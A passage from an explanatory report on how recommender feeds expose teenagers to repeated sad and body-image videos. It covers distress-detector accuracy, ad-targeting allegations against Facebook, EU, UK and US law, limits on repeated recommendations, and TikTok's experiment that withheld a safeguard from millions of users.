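Only 40,000 of the 135,000 flagged teenagers, or about 30%, are in acute distress. The detector wrongly flags one in ten teenagers who are not in acute distress, but there are 19 times as many of them as there are teenagers who are. Specificity would have to rise to about 96%, at the same sensitivity, for half the flags to be correct.

Real tools also produce mostly false positives. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies, most of which used health records. Specificity was 91% to 95%, but only 6% to 17% of the people flagged later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm. The researchers concluded that the algorithms were too inaccurate for screening.

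In *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents*, a national study from 2026, the models missed about two-thirds of the adolescents who had attempted suicide, and only 23% to 27% of those they flagged had attempted suicide. The models were 95% to 96% accurate overall, but attempts were so rare in the sample that a model that flagged nobody would have been about 97% accurate.

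A detector of present distress may do better than these tools, since low mood is more common than suicide attempts and detecting it doesn't require a prediction. But a platform that advertises a detector as "95% accurate" has told the public very little about how many of its flags are right.

### What an error costs

Whether 30% precision is good enough depends on what the platform does when a user is flagged. In the example, the detector raises about 2.4 false alarms for each distressed teenager it finds. Acting on every flag is worthwhile only if the benefit to that teenager outweighs the total harm to the users flagged by mistake.

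| Response | If the teenager is not in distress | If the detector misses a distressed teenager |
|---|---|---|
| A milder feed | She loses some videos she might have wanted | Her feed stays as it was |
| A helpline notice | She dismisses it, and may ignore the next one | She has to find help another way |
| A call to emergency services | Strangers arrive at her home, and her family may learn things she had kept private | Nobody comes |

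Making the feed milder could easily be worth 2.4 false alarms if people can still find the videos they want, but calling the emergency services for all 135,000 teenagers clearly would not be. A platform can use a low threshold for changing the feed and a much higher one for calling the emergency services, with a person checking each case. However, at five minutes per case, checking all 135,000 flags would take 11,250 hours, and a stranger would read something private about each teenager. A platform could also make feeds milder without trying to detect vulnerability, by capping repeated sad videos for all teenagers.

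### Facebook's protective and commercial uses

By September 2018, Facebook's suicide-risk classifier had contributed to more than 1,000 wellness checks, in which first responders visit someone who may be in danger. Card doesn't report how many of these people were actually at risk, so we can't judge the system's accuracy from this number. Meta's *Suicide prevention* page describes a similar system that the company now uses in "many countries", again with human review. Instagram also alerts parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm.

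In 2017, The Australian obtained a 23-page Facebook document about young people's emotions and advertising. Dixit summarised the newspaper's account in *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*. The document described how Facebook could use the posts and interactions of young people, some as young as 14, to work out when they felt "anxious", "useless" or a "failure". It also explained how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost".

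Facebook called the article misleading. In its public reply, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, the company denied offering tools to target people by emotional state. It said that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and that nobody had used it to target ads. It admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a policy director at Facebook until 2017, contradicted this denial before a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She testified that Facebook could identify when users aged 13 to 17 felt "worthless or helpless or like a failure" and that it shared this information with advertisers (hearing transcript in Lima-Strong, 2025). She added that when a girl deleted a selfie, the company treated it as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Meta has dismissed her book about the company as a mix of old claims and false accusations about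 its executives.

A week later, Senator Grassley (2025), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the 2017 denial "appears misleading". The letter quotes messages sent while Facebook was preparing its response to The Australian. Joel Kaplan, then a vice-president, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it didn't target people based on insecurity or how they felt. A privacy executive replied, "That's correct, unfortunately".

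The messages suggest that executives thought the public denial went further than they could support. They don't show that an advertiser ever reached a particular teenager because she felt low. Wynn-Williams's testimony is more direct, but the documents quoted in the letter don't confirm its details.

Inaccurate detection would be much less of a problem for an advertiser than for an emergency service. In the example, a flagged teenager is about six times as likely to be in distress as an average one. That could be very useful for selling beauty products, because showing an ad to the wrong person costs almost nothing.

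### The law in late 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans companies from processing data about a person's health, including mental health, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that the GDPR's protection for sensitive data also covers facts that someone could infer from other data. A label such as "probably depressed" would therefore almost certainly count as health data. It is less clear whether an embedding that happens to group depressed users together would count.

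These rules have complicated efforts to detect vulnerable users in order to protect them. Before the GDPR took effect in 2018, VICE News' *Facebook legally can’t roll out its suicide prevention AI in Europe* argued that Facebook would need every user's express consent. In *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (2020), Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced that software in the EU could now hide or remove posts about suicide and self-harm, but could not send them to human reviewers. The Independent's *Instagram adds new self-harm tools that can automatically detect dangerous content* reported that regulators might have treated a reviewer's decision about whether to offer help as a "mental health assessment". In April 2022, Meta began sending such posts to reviewers in the UK, but not in the EU.

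Two newer EU laws deal more directly with exploitation. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms to show ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors, or to show users of any age ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health data. These bans would cover the kind of advertising Wynn-Williams described, but not how platforms rank ordinary videos. For ranking, the Act relies on broader duties to protect minors and requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling.

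Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers teenagers because of their age, but it probably doesn't cover an adult's low mood unless that amounts to a disability. Proving distortion and significant harm would also be difficult for a feed that only responds to watch time. The Act's separate ban on inferring emotions applies only in workplaces and schools, and its definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data, such as a face or voice.

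The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection varies by state. Washington's My Health My Data Act explicitly covers health information that a company infers from other data, including through machine learning. Companies must get consent to collect it unless they need it to provide a service the user requested, and residents can sue. Maryland's privacy law, in effect since October 2025, bans companies from selling sensitive data and from targeting ads at anyone they know or should know is under 18. It defines health data as personal data that a company uses to identify someone's health status. A distress label would fit that definition, but an embedding used only to rank videos might not.

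These laws may therefore place a heavier burden on a platform that builds a distress detector to protect users than on one whose feed sorts users by mood without anyone intending it.

### Purpose limits and on-device processing

A platform that wants to show distressed users a milder feed may first have to identify them, and an advertiser could use the same information to learn when they are easiest to persuade. Fairness research has a similar problem. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* aims for recommendations that don't depend on sensitive attributes, but its method first uses AI agents to infer those attributes.

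A purpose limit is a rule that a company may use data for one thing only. A platform could keep distress scores in a separate system that can reduce repetition in the feed but has no connection to advertising, and delete each score within a day. Outside auditors could check that the system stays separate. This would make the misuse that Wynn-Williams described harder to carry out and easier to prove. But the user's embedding may contain much of the same information, and the ranking system still needs it, so the limit would have to cover embeddings too, for example by forbidding the company to use them to choose ads.

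On-device processing would keep the score on the user's phone, so the company would have no score to sell to advertisers. The Chinese platform in the sleep-reminder experiment already sends its app 10 to 20 videos at a time. An app like this could estimate the user's mood from recent viewing and space out the sad videos in each batch.

Even if a phone calculated a user's vulnerability score and never shared it, the company could still make its own estimate from watch times, unless it stopped collecting them. It might also notice that some phones kept moving sad videos down the list. A score that never leaves the phone can't be used to alert a human reviewer, so on-device processing is much better suited to making a feed milder than to responding to emergencies.

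## Limits on repeated recommendations of sad and body-image content

Dispersal means spacing out videos on one theme or capping their number. A platform can do this without working out who is distressed, because it can apply the limit to everyone or to everyone under 18.

### Why the limit has to cover a run of videos

Limits have to apply to the sequence of videos a person sees, because moderating posts one at a time doesn't work well for content such as break-up videos. Removing a break-up video takes it away from everyone who would watch one and move on, while keeping it lets the feed show forty like it to someone whose partner has just left. TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) uses much the same example, and also mentions videos about loneliness or weight loss that become "the majority of what someone watches".

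YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens* says that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves when they repeatedly see idealised standards, and gives this as a reason for treating young people differently.

There is less evidence about the effects of repetition than about whether sad or body-image material can make people feel worse. Kelly and Sharot, for example, compared two negative web pages with two neutral ones, but did not vary the number of negative pages. Forty sad videos in one evening could plausibly do more harm than forty spread over a month, but the platforms seem to rely mainly on their advisers' judgement that this is so.

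### How dispersal works

Grover and Wang, who led product teams at TikTok, outlined the company's method when they announced the Refresh button in 2023. The system looks for repeated themes, such as sadness or extreme diets, among the videos that are eligible for recommendation. If it finds several, it replaces some of them with videos about other topics. A system of this kind has to do four things:

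1. It labels each video's theme, using evidence such as the caption, hashtags, speech and images.
2. It counts how many videos on that theme the user has recently received.
3. It holds back further ones by lowering their scores, requiring a gap between them or setting a maximum.
4. It fills the empty places with other videos.

Lowering scores is the gentlest version of the third step. In the earlier scoring example, a sad clip scored 28.10 and a comedy clip 13.55. If the platform cuts a sad clip's score by a fifth for each sad video the user has recently seen, the clip still ranks first after three, at 14.39, and falls behind the comedy clip after four, at 11.51. But if the predicted watch time for the sad clip is 60 seconds instead of 27, its score starts at 61.10, and the comedy clip doesn't overtake it until the user has seen seven. Lowering scores therefore gives the weakest protection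 to the people who linger longest. A gap or a maximum avoids this, because a high score can't override it.

### A session of 300 videos

Suppose a user watches 300 videos in an evening. Without a limit, 120 of them would be sad, and the labeller would label 72 of those as sad. A limit of 30 labelled videos removes 42, but the 48 unlabelled sad videos remain. She sees 30 + 48 = 78 sad videos, or 26% of the session.

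The platform then has 42 places to fill. If it fills them with unlabelled videos from the same mix, 48 in every 228 will be sad videos that the labeller missed, so about nine of the replacements will be sad. That brings the total number of sad videos to 87, or 29%. The real figure could easily be higher, because the system still predicts that she will watch sad videos for a long time, and the limit doesn't apply to unlabelled ones. If half the replacements were sad, she would see 99, and the limit would have lost half its effect.

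A stricter maximum helps less than a better labeller:

| Maximum | Share of sad videos labelled | Sad videos seen, before replacements | Share of session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 120 | 40% |
| 30 | 60% | 78 | 26% |
| 15 | 60% | 63 | 21% |
| 0 | 60% | 48 | 16% |
| 30 | 90% | 42 | 14% |

With a weaker labeller, even a complete ban on labelled videos can leave more sad videos in the feed than a limit of 30 does with a labeller that catches nine in ten. Meta's older screening tools missed 98.5% of sensitive posts. A labeller that poor would catch about two of the 120 sad videos, so the feed would never reach the limit and the limit would have no effect.

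A maximum also takes effect late. Labelled videos make up about a quarter of this feed, so the user doesn't reach 30 of them until she has watched 125 videos. The maximum doesn't change her feed before then, and if she stops after 100 videos, it never applies. A gap rule that allows one labelled video in every ten also allows 30 over the evening, but it works from the start. After 100 videos she would have seen 26 sad ones instead of 40.

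The effect of a limit also depends on how far back the system counts. Grover and Wang describe a check on a set of eligible videos, but don't mention whether videos from earlier sets count. Suppose the app sends videos in batches of 15 and allows three labelled videos per batch, without counting earlier batches. Every batch would pass the check, but over 300 videos the user could still receive 60 labelled videos and the 48 unlabelled ones, or 36% of the session.

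### What TikTok, YouTube and Instagram have announced

TikTok's 2021 announcement described tests covering extreme dieting or fitness, sadness and break-ups. In 2023, Grover and Wang listed sadness, extreme exercise or dieting, and sexually suggestive videos, and reported more than 15 updates to the system in a year. Neither announcement limits the safeguard to teenagers, gives a threshold or reports results. TikTok did study the safeguard's effect by withholding it from about 10% of its US users, according to *Blackburn, Blumenthal Press TikTok for Intentionally Withholding Safety Features From Children* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

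Outside tests suggest that sad videos still reach feeds in large numbers. Up to half of the videos in Amnesty International's French test feeds were sad or depressive, years after TikTok announced dispersal. Language may partly explain this. Grover and Wang wrote in 2023 that TikTok was still extending the system to more languages. In January 2026, mental health videos made up about 45% of the feeds of English-language accounts that lingered on them, but many of those videos were not sad and may not have counted towards any limit.

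TikTok's Refresh button resets recommendations on every theme but doesn't change followed accounts or existing filters. Its effect lasts for 200 videos, so in the example it would wear off two-thirds of the way through the evening.

YouTube began limiting repeated recommendations of certain kinds of videos to teenagers in the United States in late 2023, and later extended the limits worldwide. The first three categories were videos that compare physical features and idealise some of them, videos that idealise particular fitness levels or body weights, and videos of intimidation or fights without contact. YouTube has since added bad financial advice, delinquency, and videos that show teenagers being cruel or encourage them to ridicule others. Because the list does not include sadness, the limits might vary the feed of a teenager who lingers on weight-loss videos but not, at least under these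 categories, the feed of one who lingers on videos about grief.

Instagram started later. In June 2026, Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) announced a test of limits on posts about subjects such as nutrition, weightlifting and coping with anxiety. The test covers Teen Accounts, the restricted accounts that Instagram automatically gives users under 18. Deccan Chronicle reported that Meta's own council on eating disorders and body image was among the advisers that had urged Instagram to show teenagers less fitness and beauty content.

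| Platform | Themes | Ages | Public threshold | Published results on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Sadness, extreme exercise or dieting, sexually suggestive videos | No age limit announced | No | None in its announcements |
| YouTube | Body comparison, idealised fitness or weight, and four themes unrelated to mood or body image | Under 18 | No | None in its announcements |
| Instagram (test) | Examples are nutrition, weightlifting and coping with anxiety | Teenagers | No | None in its announcement |

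Meta published an outside assessment with its announcement, but it measured how much mature content teenagers saw, not how often they were shown similar posts. Alice, a safety-testing company, found that Teen Accounts on the default setting saw 68% less mature content than teenagers' accounts on a competing app. Meta also reported that most parents judged fewer than 2% of a sample of recommended Facebook posts inappropriate for teenagers. Those parents rated posts individually, so they could have approved each of forty weightlifting posts without being asked whether a fourteen-year-old should see all forty in a row.

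A smaller test by the campaign group Accountable Tech had less favourable results. *Scary Feeds* reports that Instagram recommended body-image and disordered-eating content to four of five test Teen Accounts. Five accounts are too few to show how common this is, and the group ran its test before Instagram began testing limits on repetition.

### Rules in the UK and the EU

The UK has gone furthest in naming this kind of content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, issued its children's code under the Online Safety Act in July 2025. Ofcom's *The causes and impacts of online harms to children* identifies "body stigma content", which stigmatises body types or physical features, and "depression content", which promotes depression. Both are "non-designated content", which Ofcom defines as content outside the Act's listed categories that presents "a material risk of significant harm" to an appreciable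 number of children. Services must assess the risks from both, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and the code's protective measures have applied since July 25.

Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* contains three measures on recommender systems. Under the first, services should keep posts that are likely to be among the most harmful kinds, including suicide, self-harm and eating disorder content, out of children's feeds. Under the second, they should make less severe kinds, including depression and body stigma content, less prominent. Under the third, large, riskier services should let children give negative feedback on a recommended post, then stop showing that post and reduce the chance of similar ones. This gives a button like "Not interested" some regulatory force, but it still depends on children using the button.

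None of these measures sets a maximum number of such videos or a minimum gap between them, and the Act makes such limits harder to require. Some of its main duties cover only harm that comes from the nature of the content, "rather than the fact of its dissemination". These duties cover a video that promotes hopelessness, but probably not break-up videos that are harmless individually, even if a child is shown forty of them. This restriction doesn't apply to the Act's broader duty to manage risks to children, so Ofcom may have some power to address repetition. But for non-designated content, a service only has to deal with the kinds that its own risk assessment has identified.

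Figueiredo (2025) reported in *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes* that a senior Ofcom official said algorithms must go beyond protecting children from content already flagged as harmful and take a more "precautionary" approach. The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), the charity set up after Molly Russell's death, called Ofcom's code "wholly insufficient" and its protection against algorithmic harm inadequate. The changes in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* (2026) wouldn't answer that criticism, because they deal only with public-safety crises.

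The EU has approached the problem through app design. The European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May. Both cases cover possible addictive design and "rabbit hole" effects. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design broke the law, citing features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok had the right to respond before any final ruling.

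If the Commission forces changes to personalisation, those changes could weaken the feedback loop in feeds for every theme, including ones that no labeller recognises. The Act already lets EU users opt out of personalised feeds on the largest platforms. British users had no such option in 2024, when Computing's *Tech firms must 'tame' algorithms as part of new child safety code* compared the EU and UK rules.

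### Meta's settlement with US states

On August 26, 2026, Meta settled with a coalition of attorneys general who had accused it of designing addictive products for children. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years without admitting wrongdoing, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). A judge entered final judgment the same day. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) gives the amount as $17.1 billion for the 27 attorneys general the judgment covers.

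Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift, and will no longer see like counts. Meta (2026) also lists default blocks at night, muted notifications during school hours and new controls for parents. The only reported term that changes how the apps choose posts will let young users select a feed without personalisation, much like the one in TikTok's settlement with Alabama. None of the reported terms limits repetition of a theme or changes how much watch time counts in the ordinary feed.

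A time limit reduces the number of sad videos someone sees, but not the share of the feed they make up. At 24 seconds per video, 300 videos take two hours, so the user in the example could watch all 120 sad ones within a two-hour limit. If she normally watched for three hours, the limit would cut the number of sad videos she saw by a third. The feed without personalisation would reduce the number much more, but only if she chose it. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, argues that the underlying data practices still need addressing.

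### Caps compared with changing the score

Dispersal acts after the system has already misread a long watch as interest. The alternative is to stop rewarding the long watch. The earlier example shows how this would change the ranking, using the same invented weights and viewing patterns:

| What counts towards the score | Comedy clip | Sad clip |
|---|---|---|
| All watch time | 13.55 | 28.10 |
| Only the first 10 seconds of each viewing | 8.05 | 9.70 |
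| No watch time | 1.55 | 1.10 |

Without watch time, the comedy clip ranks higher because people are more likely to like it and comment on it. Removing watch time requires no labeller, so it works equally well on the 48 sad videos that the labeller missed. But it affects every subject, and users like only a small proportion of what they see, so the platform would lose much of its information about everyone's interests. Some of the effect could also return if the system still used past watch time to predict who will press like.

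Counting only the first ten seconds of watch time distinguishes a quick skip from a real viewing, but a second play no longer adds anything. The sad clip still ranks higher here, but by a much smaller margin, so a few more likes for the comedy clip could reverse the order.

A platform could instead ignore watch time on sad videos only. This would have little effect on other users, but it relies on the same labeller as a cap and would miss the same videos. However, it stops the system from learning from those long viewings. With a cap, the system can keep recording that the user watches sad videos to the end, and her feed fills up with them again whenever the count restarts.

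Caps work regardless of what brought the sad videos into the feed. A user who likes and searches for such videos would still receive many of them if the system ignored watch time, but a cap would limit the recommendations. Few users would reach the cap, so most feeds would stay the same. The two remedies fail in different circumstances, so combining a gap rule with less credit for long viewings and replays would probably work better than either alone.

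### The risk to recovery posts

A labeller that flags sadness or eating disorders will also flag posts by people who are recovering. Grover and Wang acknowledge this risk. Experts had told TikTok that shutting out people who talk about difficult feelings can increase isolation and stigma, and that seeing how others cope can help, especially for teenagers. TikTok therefore allows recovery and educational videos but limits how often it recommends them. Instagram's test goes further, since its main examples of content to limit include posts about coping with anxiety.

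Which videos a cap keeps matters as much as how many. Suppose 24 of the 72 labelled videos in the example are about recovery. If the platform keeps the 30 with the highest scores, and those scores depend mostly on watch time, it keeps the videos people watch longest. A 15-second video explaining how to talk to a doctor would lose its place to a two-minute video expressing sadness. The feed would contain fewer sad videos, but a smaller proportion of them might be useful.

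The platform could fill the 30 places with recovery posts first, or exempt them from the cap. Either would require a second labeller that can tell recovery from distress. Hashtags are not good enough, because many of the recovery posts that Griffiths and colleagues examined could reinforce an eating disorder. An exemption based on hashtags would let those posts past the cap and give creators a reason to add the hashtag to any post.

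A limit on recommendations still leaves search and followed accounts open, so someone who already knows she wants recovery videos can find as many as she likes. The limit mostly affects people who would have come across such a video by chance, including those who have not yet realised that they need help.

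## TikTok's experiment that withheld its filter-bubble safeguard

By early 2022 TikTok had turned on its safeguard against runs of sad or dieting videos for about 90% of its US users. It kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, on the old version as a holdout group so that it could measure the safeguard's effect. TikTok calls such a test a backtest.

Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the experiment on August 4, 2026, in an article about an internal review that a court had sealed. Members of TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote the 14-page review in March 2023, after the magazine asked the company about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who had died by suicide the year before.

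Two senators complained in a letter (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026) that when TikTok announced its tests of the safeguard in December 2021, it did not disclose that millions of people, including minors, would go without the protection.

*Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that the reviewers called the decision "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU". DAU means daily active users, so TikTok wanted to know whether fewer people would open the app each day if their feeds were less repetitive. If repetition bores users, as "TikTok Algo 101" predicts, the safeguard would be good for business. But people who linger on one theme might come back less often if the feed offered them less of it.

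### The review of Chase Nasca's account

TikTok randomly placed Chase's account in the holdout group on January 25, 2022, weeks before his death. The reviewers later examined the 7,563 videos the account received in his last two weeks, or about 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but didn't break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% broke them.

Even perfect moderation would therefore have removed only about one in eight of these videos. The rest were the kind that TikTok had built the safeguard to space out. Some were about suicide awareness or ordinary break-ups, so the 73% includes videos that would not be harmful on their own.

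The review points to Chase's searches and other actions as well as his watch time. Many of his searches were about sports and comedy, but he also searched for songs about loneliness and hopelessness. The reviewers thought these searches had probably triggered the recommendations. He also replayed at least one distressing video and marked others as favourites. A search for a sad song is a deliberate request, but the user is unlikely to want thousands of sad videos. The published findings do not separate the effect of his searches from the effect of his viewing.

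A friend told Businessweek that the videos Chase shared changed from funny ones to ones about suicide around the time he entered the holdout group. Published accounts differ on whether TikTok switched off a safeguard he already had or kept him on the old version. If TikTok switched off the safeguard, the test could well have changed his feed that week. If he stayed on the old version, nothing changed the day he entered the test, and something else must explain the shift. Either way, the friend's account alone can't establish whether the experiment contributed to his death.

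### What a holdout group can show

TikTok assigned users to the two groups at random, so any later difference too large to be chance is probably due to the safeguard. In a hypothetical example, if sad videos made up 6% of the average feed in the holdout group and 5% in the group with the safeguard, TikTok could conclude that the safeguard removed about one sad video in six.

The average would fall just as much if the safeguard cut the share of sad videos from 55% to 5% for one user in 50 and did nothing for anyone else. To find out whether that had happened, TikTok would have to compare users whose feeds were similarly sad before the test.

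TikTok has not published any comparison between the groups. The senators asked for the complete results, including how much the safeguard reduced exposure. The review covers one account and does not compare it with a similar account that had the safeguard. The reviewers wrote that TikTok's prevention strategies "did not take effect on this user by design". That is why Chase had no protection, but the review does not measure how much protection other users had.

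The safeguard may not have made much difference, given how many sad videos reached Amnesty International's later test accounts. Chase's mother also found that TikTok was still recommending videos about suicide to his account a year after he died. TikTok kept the same users in these tests for six months to a year, so the account may have had the safeguard by then, though her viewing could have kept those recommendations coming.

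To compare harm as well as exposure, TikTok would have had to survey both groups about their mood. The published passages mention daily use and "core metrics" but no such survey.

### The size and length of the test

Companies need very large groups to detect small changes in daily use. The table is based on the assumptions that TikTok had 150 million US users and that 60% of them (an invented figure) opened the app on a given day. It shows the smallest change in total daily users that TikTok would have an 80% chance of detecting from one day's figures, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

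| Share held out | People held out | Smallest detectable change in daily users |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 million | 56,000 |
| 1% | 1.5 million | 170,000 |
| 0.1% | 150,000 | 530,000 |

Testing whether the safeguard reduces sad videos would take far fewer people. If one user in 100 has a feed full of sad videos, the share of sad videos varies among those users with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the safeguard lowers that share by five points, then by the same standard the holdout group would need about 125 such users. A random group of 12,500 people would contain that many, and TikTok held out 1,200 times as many people.

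A group of 15 million is therefore much better suited to measuring a slight effect on the business than to checking whether the safeguard works. Finding out whether it prevents rare, severe harm might require millions of people, but it could not be done with usage data, however large the group.

The reviewers recommended shrinking the holdout group to less than 1% of users and keeping each person in it for seven days. According to an update to the review, a test one-tenth the size still left at least 1.8 million US users without the safeguard. If TikTok drew a new random 1% of users every week for a year, about 41% of all users would spend at least one week without the safeguard, although the total time people spent unprotected would be a tenth of what it was with a 10% group.

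Seven days may also be too short to learn what TikTok wanted to know. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell only at first. A company that tested such a change for only a week might abandon a safeguard because of a temporary drop in watch time. Longer tests measure daily use better, but they leave the same people unprotected for longer.

A former team leader in TikTok's trust and safety department told Businessweek that he hadn't known about the test, though he worked there when it began. He said such tests were common in the industry, but that this one withheld the safeguard from far too many users and should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos. TikTok replied that the test was a routine check of whether safety changes were working as intended, and that the company had since refined its methods. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from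 15 million US users* reports that TikTok did not address his criticisms directly.

TikTok's description and the reviewers' remark about daily users can both be accurate, since one experiment can measure both safety and business effects. But only measuring the business effects required such a large group.

### TikTok's answers to Congress

In spring 2023, after TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, testified before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, the committee asked the company to list all cases of A/B testing harming users. An A/B test compares two versions of a product, so the question covered backtests. TikTok answered on May 4, about two months after its staff reviewed Chase's account. It wrote that its Community Guidelines applied to everything users saw during such tests, and did not mention the holdout experiment. That answer did not address the problem, because most of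 the distressing videos in Chase's feed broke none of those guidelines.

In August 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal sent TikTok 13 questions, with a deadline of September 1. They asked how many minors of each age TikTok had excluded from the safeguard, whether it had assessed the risks first, and whether any current experiment withholds protections from minors to measure a business effect. They also requested the full review. They had some reason to be specific, because when they asked in 2021 for TikTok's research on teenagers' mental health, the company sent screenshots of its website and reports that were already public.

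TikTok did not respond when Carville asked about the letter. Roman (2026) reported in *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* that Blumenthal was still demanding answers the day after the deadline. On September 5, Cretalive's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek news report, said that TikTok had not wanted the two senators to see the review and that Businessweek was making it public.

TikTok hasn't answered publicly, though it may have replied privately. It also avoided questions about child safety by withdrawing from a House roundtable on national security on August 27. It said it couldn't answer them in light of Meta's settlement with the states, according to the House Select Committee on China's *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions* (2026).

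### Placebo versions of the reset button

New York's lawsuit against TikTok describes a second kind of test, on people who had asked for a different feed. The state sued in October 2024, and in May 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *TikTok's Motion to Dismiss Denied by NY State Court* (2025). New York filed an expanded complaint under seal in late August 2026, and a court made the new allegations public on October 7.

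New York alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including children and teenagers, a version of its feed-reset tool that did nothing. These users thought they had reset their recommendations. TikTok compared them with users who got the working tool to measure how the reset affected time spent on the app and advertising revenue. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, reports that a product manager for digital wellbeing objected, writing that the feature was about transparency and control and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that".

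People who press a reset button are probably unhappier with their feeds than people who don't, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of the reset. Randomly giving some of those who press it a placebo solves this problem. But TikTok could have solved it honestly by telling a random half that their reset would take effect the next day, and comparing them with the other half until then.

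Users in the holdout group went without a protection they may never have heard of, while a user who pressed the dummy button had noticed a problem, tried to fix it and received false confirmation that she had. If sad videos kept coming, she might reasonably have concluded that resetting her feed was useless and stopped trying.

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. In a statement, it said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new products and features to understand how they work in practice. The state says tests like the holdout gave users an experience TikTok had made "less safe by design". In a court filing, the company confirmed that some users in its tests may keep "the original experience" but denied that this makes the app less safe for them, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026).

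That denial is hard to reconcile with how TikTok has publicly presented the safeguard, as a protection. If the safeguard works, people without it are less safe. TikTok could more plausibly argue that it didn't yet know whether the safeguard worked, but then it should not have been so confident that withholding it was harmless.

### When withholding a safeguard is defensible

Once the safeguard was ready, TikTok could have given it to every user at little extra cost. Instead, it gave the safeguard to 90% of users and withheld it from the other 10% to collect data. That choice is more objectionable than the earlier lack of protection, when no users had the safeguard because TikTok hadn't built it yet.

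Collecting data can be a good enough reason to withhold a safeguard, because well-meant changes sometimes backfire, as the sleep reminders on the Chinese platform did. A company that gives everyone an untested safeguard may never discover that it does nothing. It can justify withholding one for a while if it doesn't know whether the safeguard helps and the people who go without it face little danger in the meantime. TikTok could fairly claim to be uncertain about the benefit, but it had built the safeguard because it thought these clusters of videos could be a problem, and it left minors exposed to them for months.

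Real consent would mean telling people what they might miss and letting them refuse, as medical researchers do with volunteers who may receive a placebo. Agreeing to an app's terms of service falls far short of this. TikTok could invite adults to join a test in which some will get a more repetitive feed, then randomly assign only those who accept. Volunteers may differ from other users, but random assignment would still make the two groups comparable with each other. Tests on teenagers would also need a parent's permission, and many teenagers would not want to explain to a parent why the question matters to them.

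Excluding minors from the test is simpler, but it would not protect a distressed 19-year-old. Excluding anyone whose feed is already full of sad videos would leave out the people the safeguard is for, so the test would show little about whether it works. A platform could instead give both test groups the safeguard at different strengths, for example by comparing a limit of one sad video in ten with a limit of one in twenty. It could also keep the limits on suicide-related videos for everyone and test only the limits on milder themes such as break-ups, much as the former TikTok employee suggested.

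A stopping rule sets in advance when a test must end. The platform could apply one to each user by switching the safeguard on as soon as more than half of the user's last 500 videos had distressing themes. At the rate Chase received videos, that rule would have applied within about a day, provided the software recognised the distressing ones. The platform would not have needed to judge his mood. Analysts could still count such a user in the holdout group, which would keep the comparison fair but make the safeguard look slightly less effective than it is.

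The platform could end the test for the whole group once it was clear that the safeguard reduced exposure. A group of 12,500 might be enough to show this, so a test on millions could reach that point quickly. After that, the only reason to continue would be to answer questions about daily use or revenue, and the staff who decide whether to stop should not be responsible for those figures.

Researchers who withhold information from participants usually tell them afterwards. In this case, Arkansas asked a court for permission to question Chase's father and show him 15 documents, including the review of his son's account. Businessweek reported that TikTok objected because the father had never seen the documents and they contained confidential discussions. A judge sided with the company.

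The Kids Online Safety Act, which a Senate committee advanced the day after Businessweek's article appeared, would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent mental health harms to minors. Blackburn told Carville that this duty would help prevent similar experiments. The related bill that the House passed in June leaves out the duty because of concerns about free speech.

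## Whether platforms may show distressed users less sad content

Most criticism of TikTok's experiment has been about the users who didn't get the safeguard, but TikTok also has to justify giving it to the others, who hadn't asked for it. A platform that shows someone fewer sad videos than she would otherwise watch is acting on a view of what is good for her, which some people would call paternalism.

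### Hard and soft paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines the term in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another if:

1. The action interferes with her liberty or autonomy.
2. She has not consented to it.
3. The first party acts only because it believes this will make her better off or promote her interests or values.

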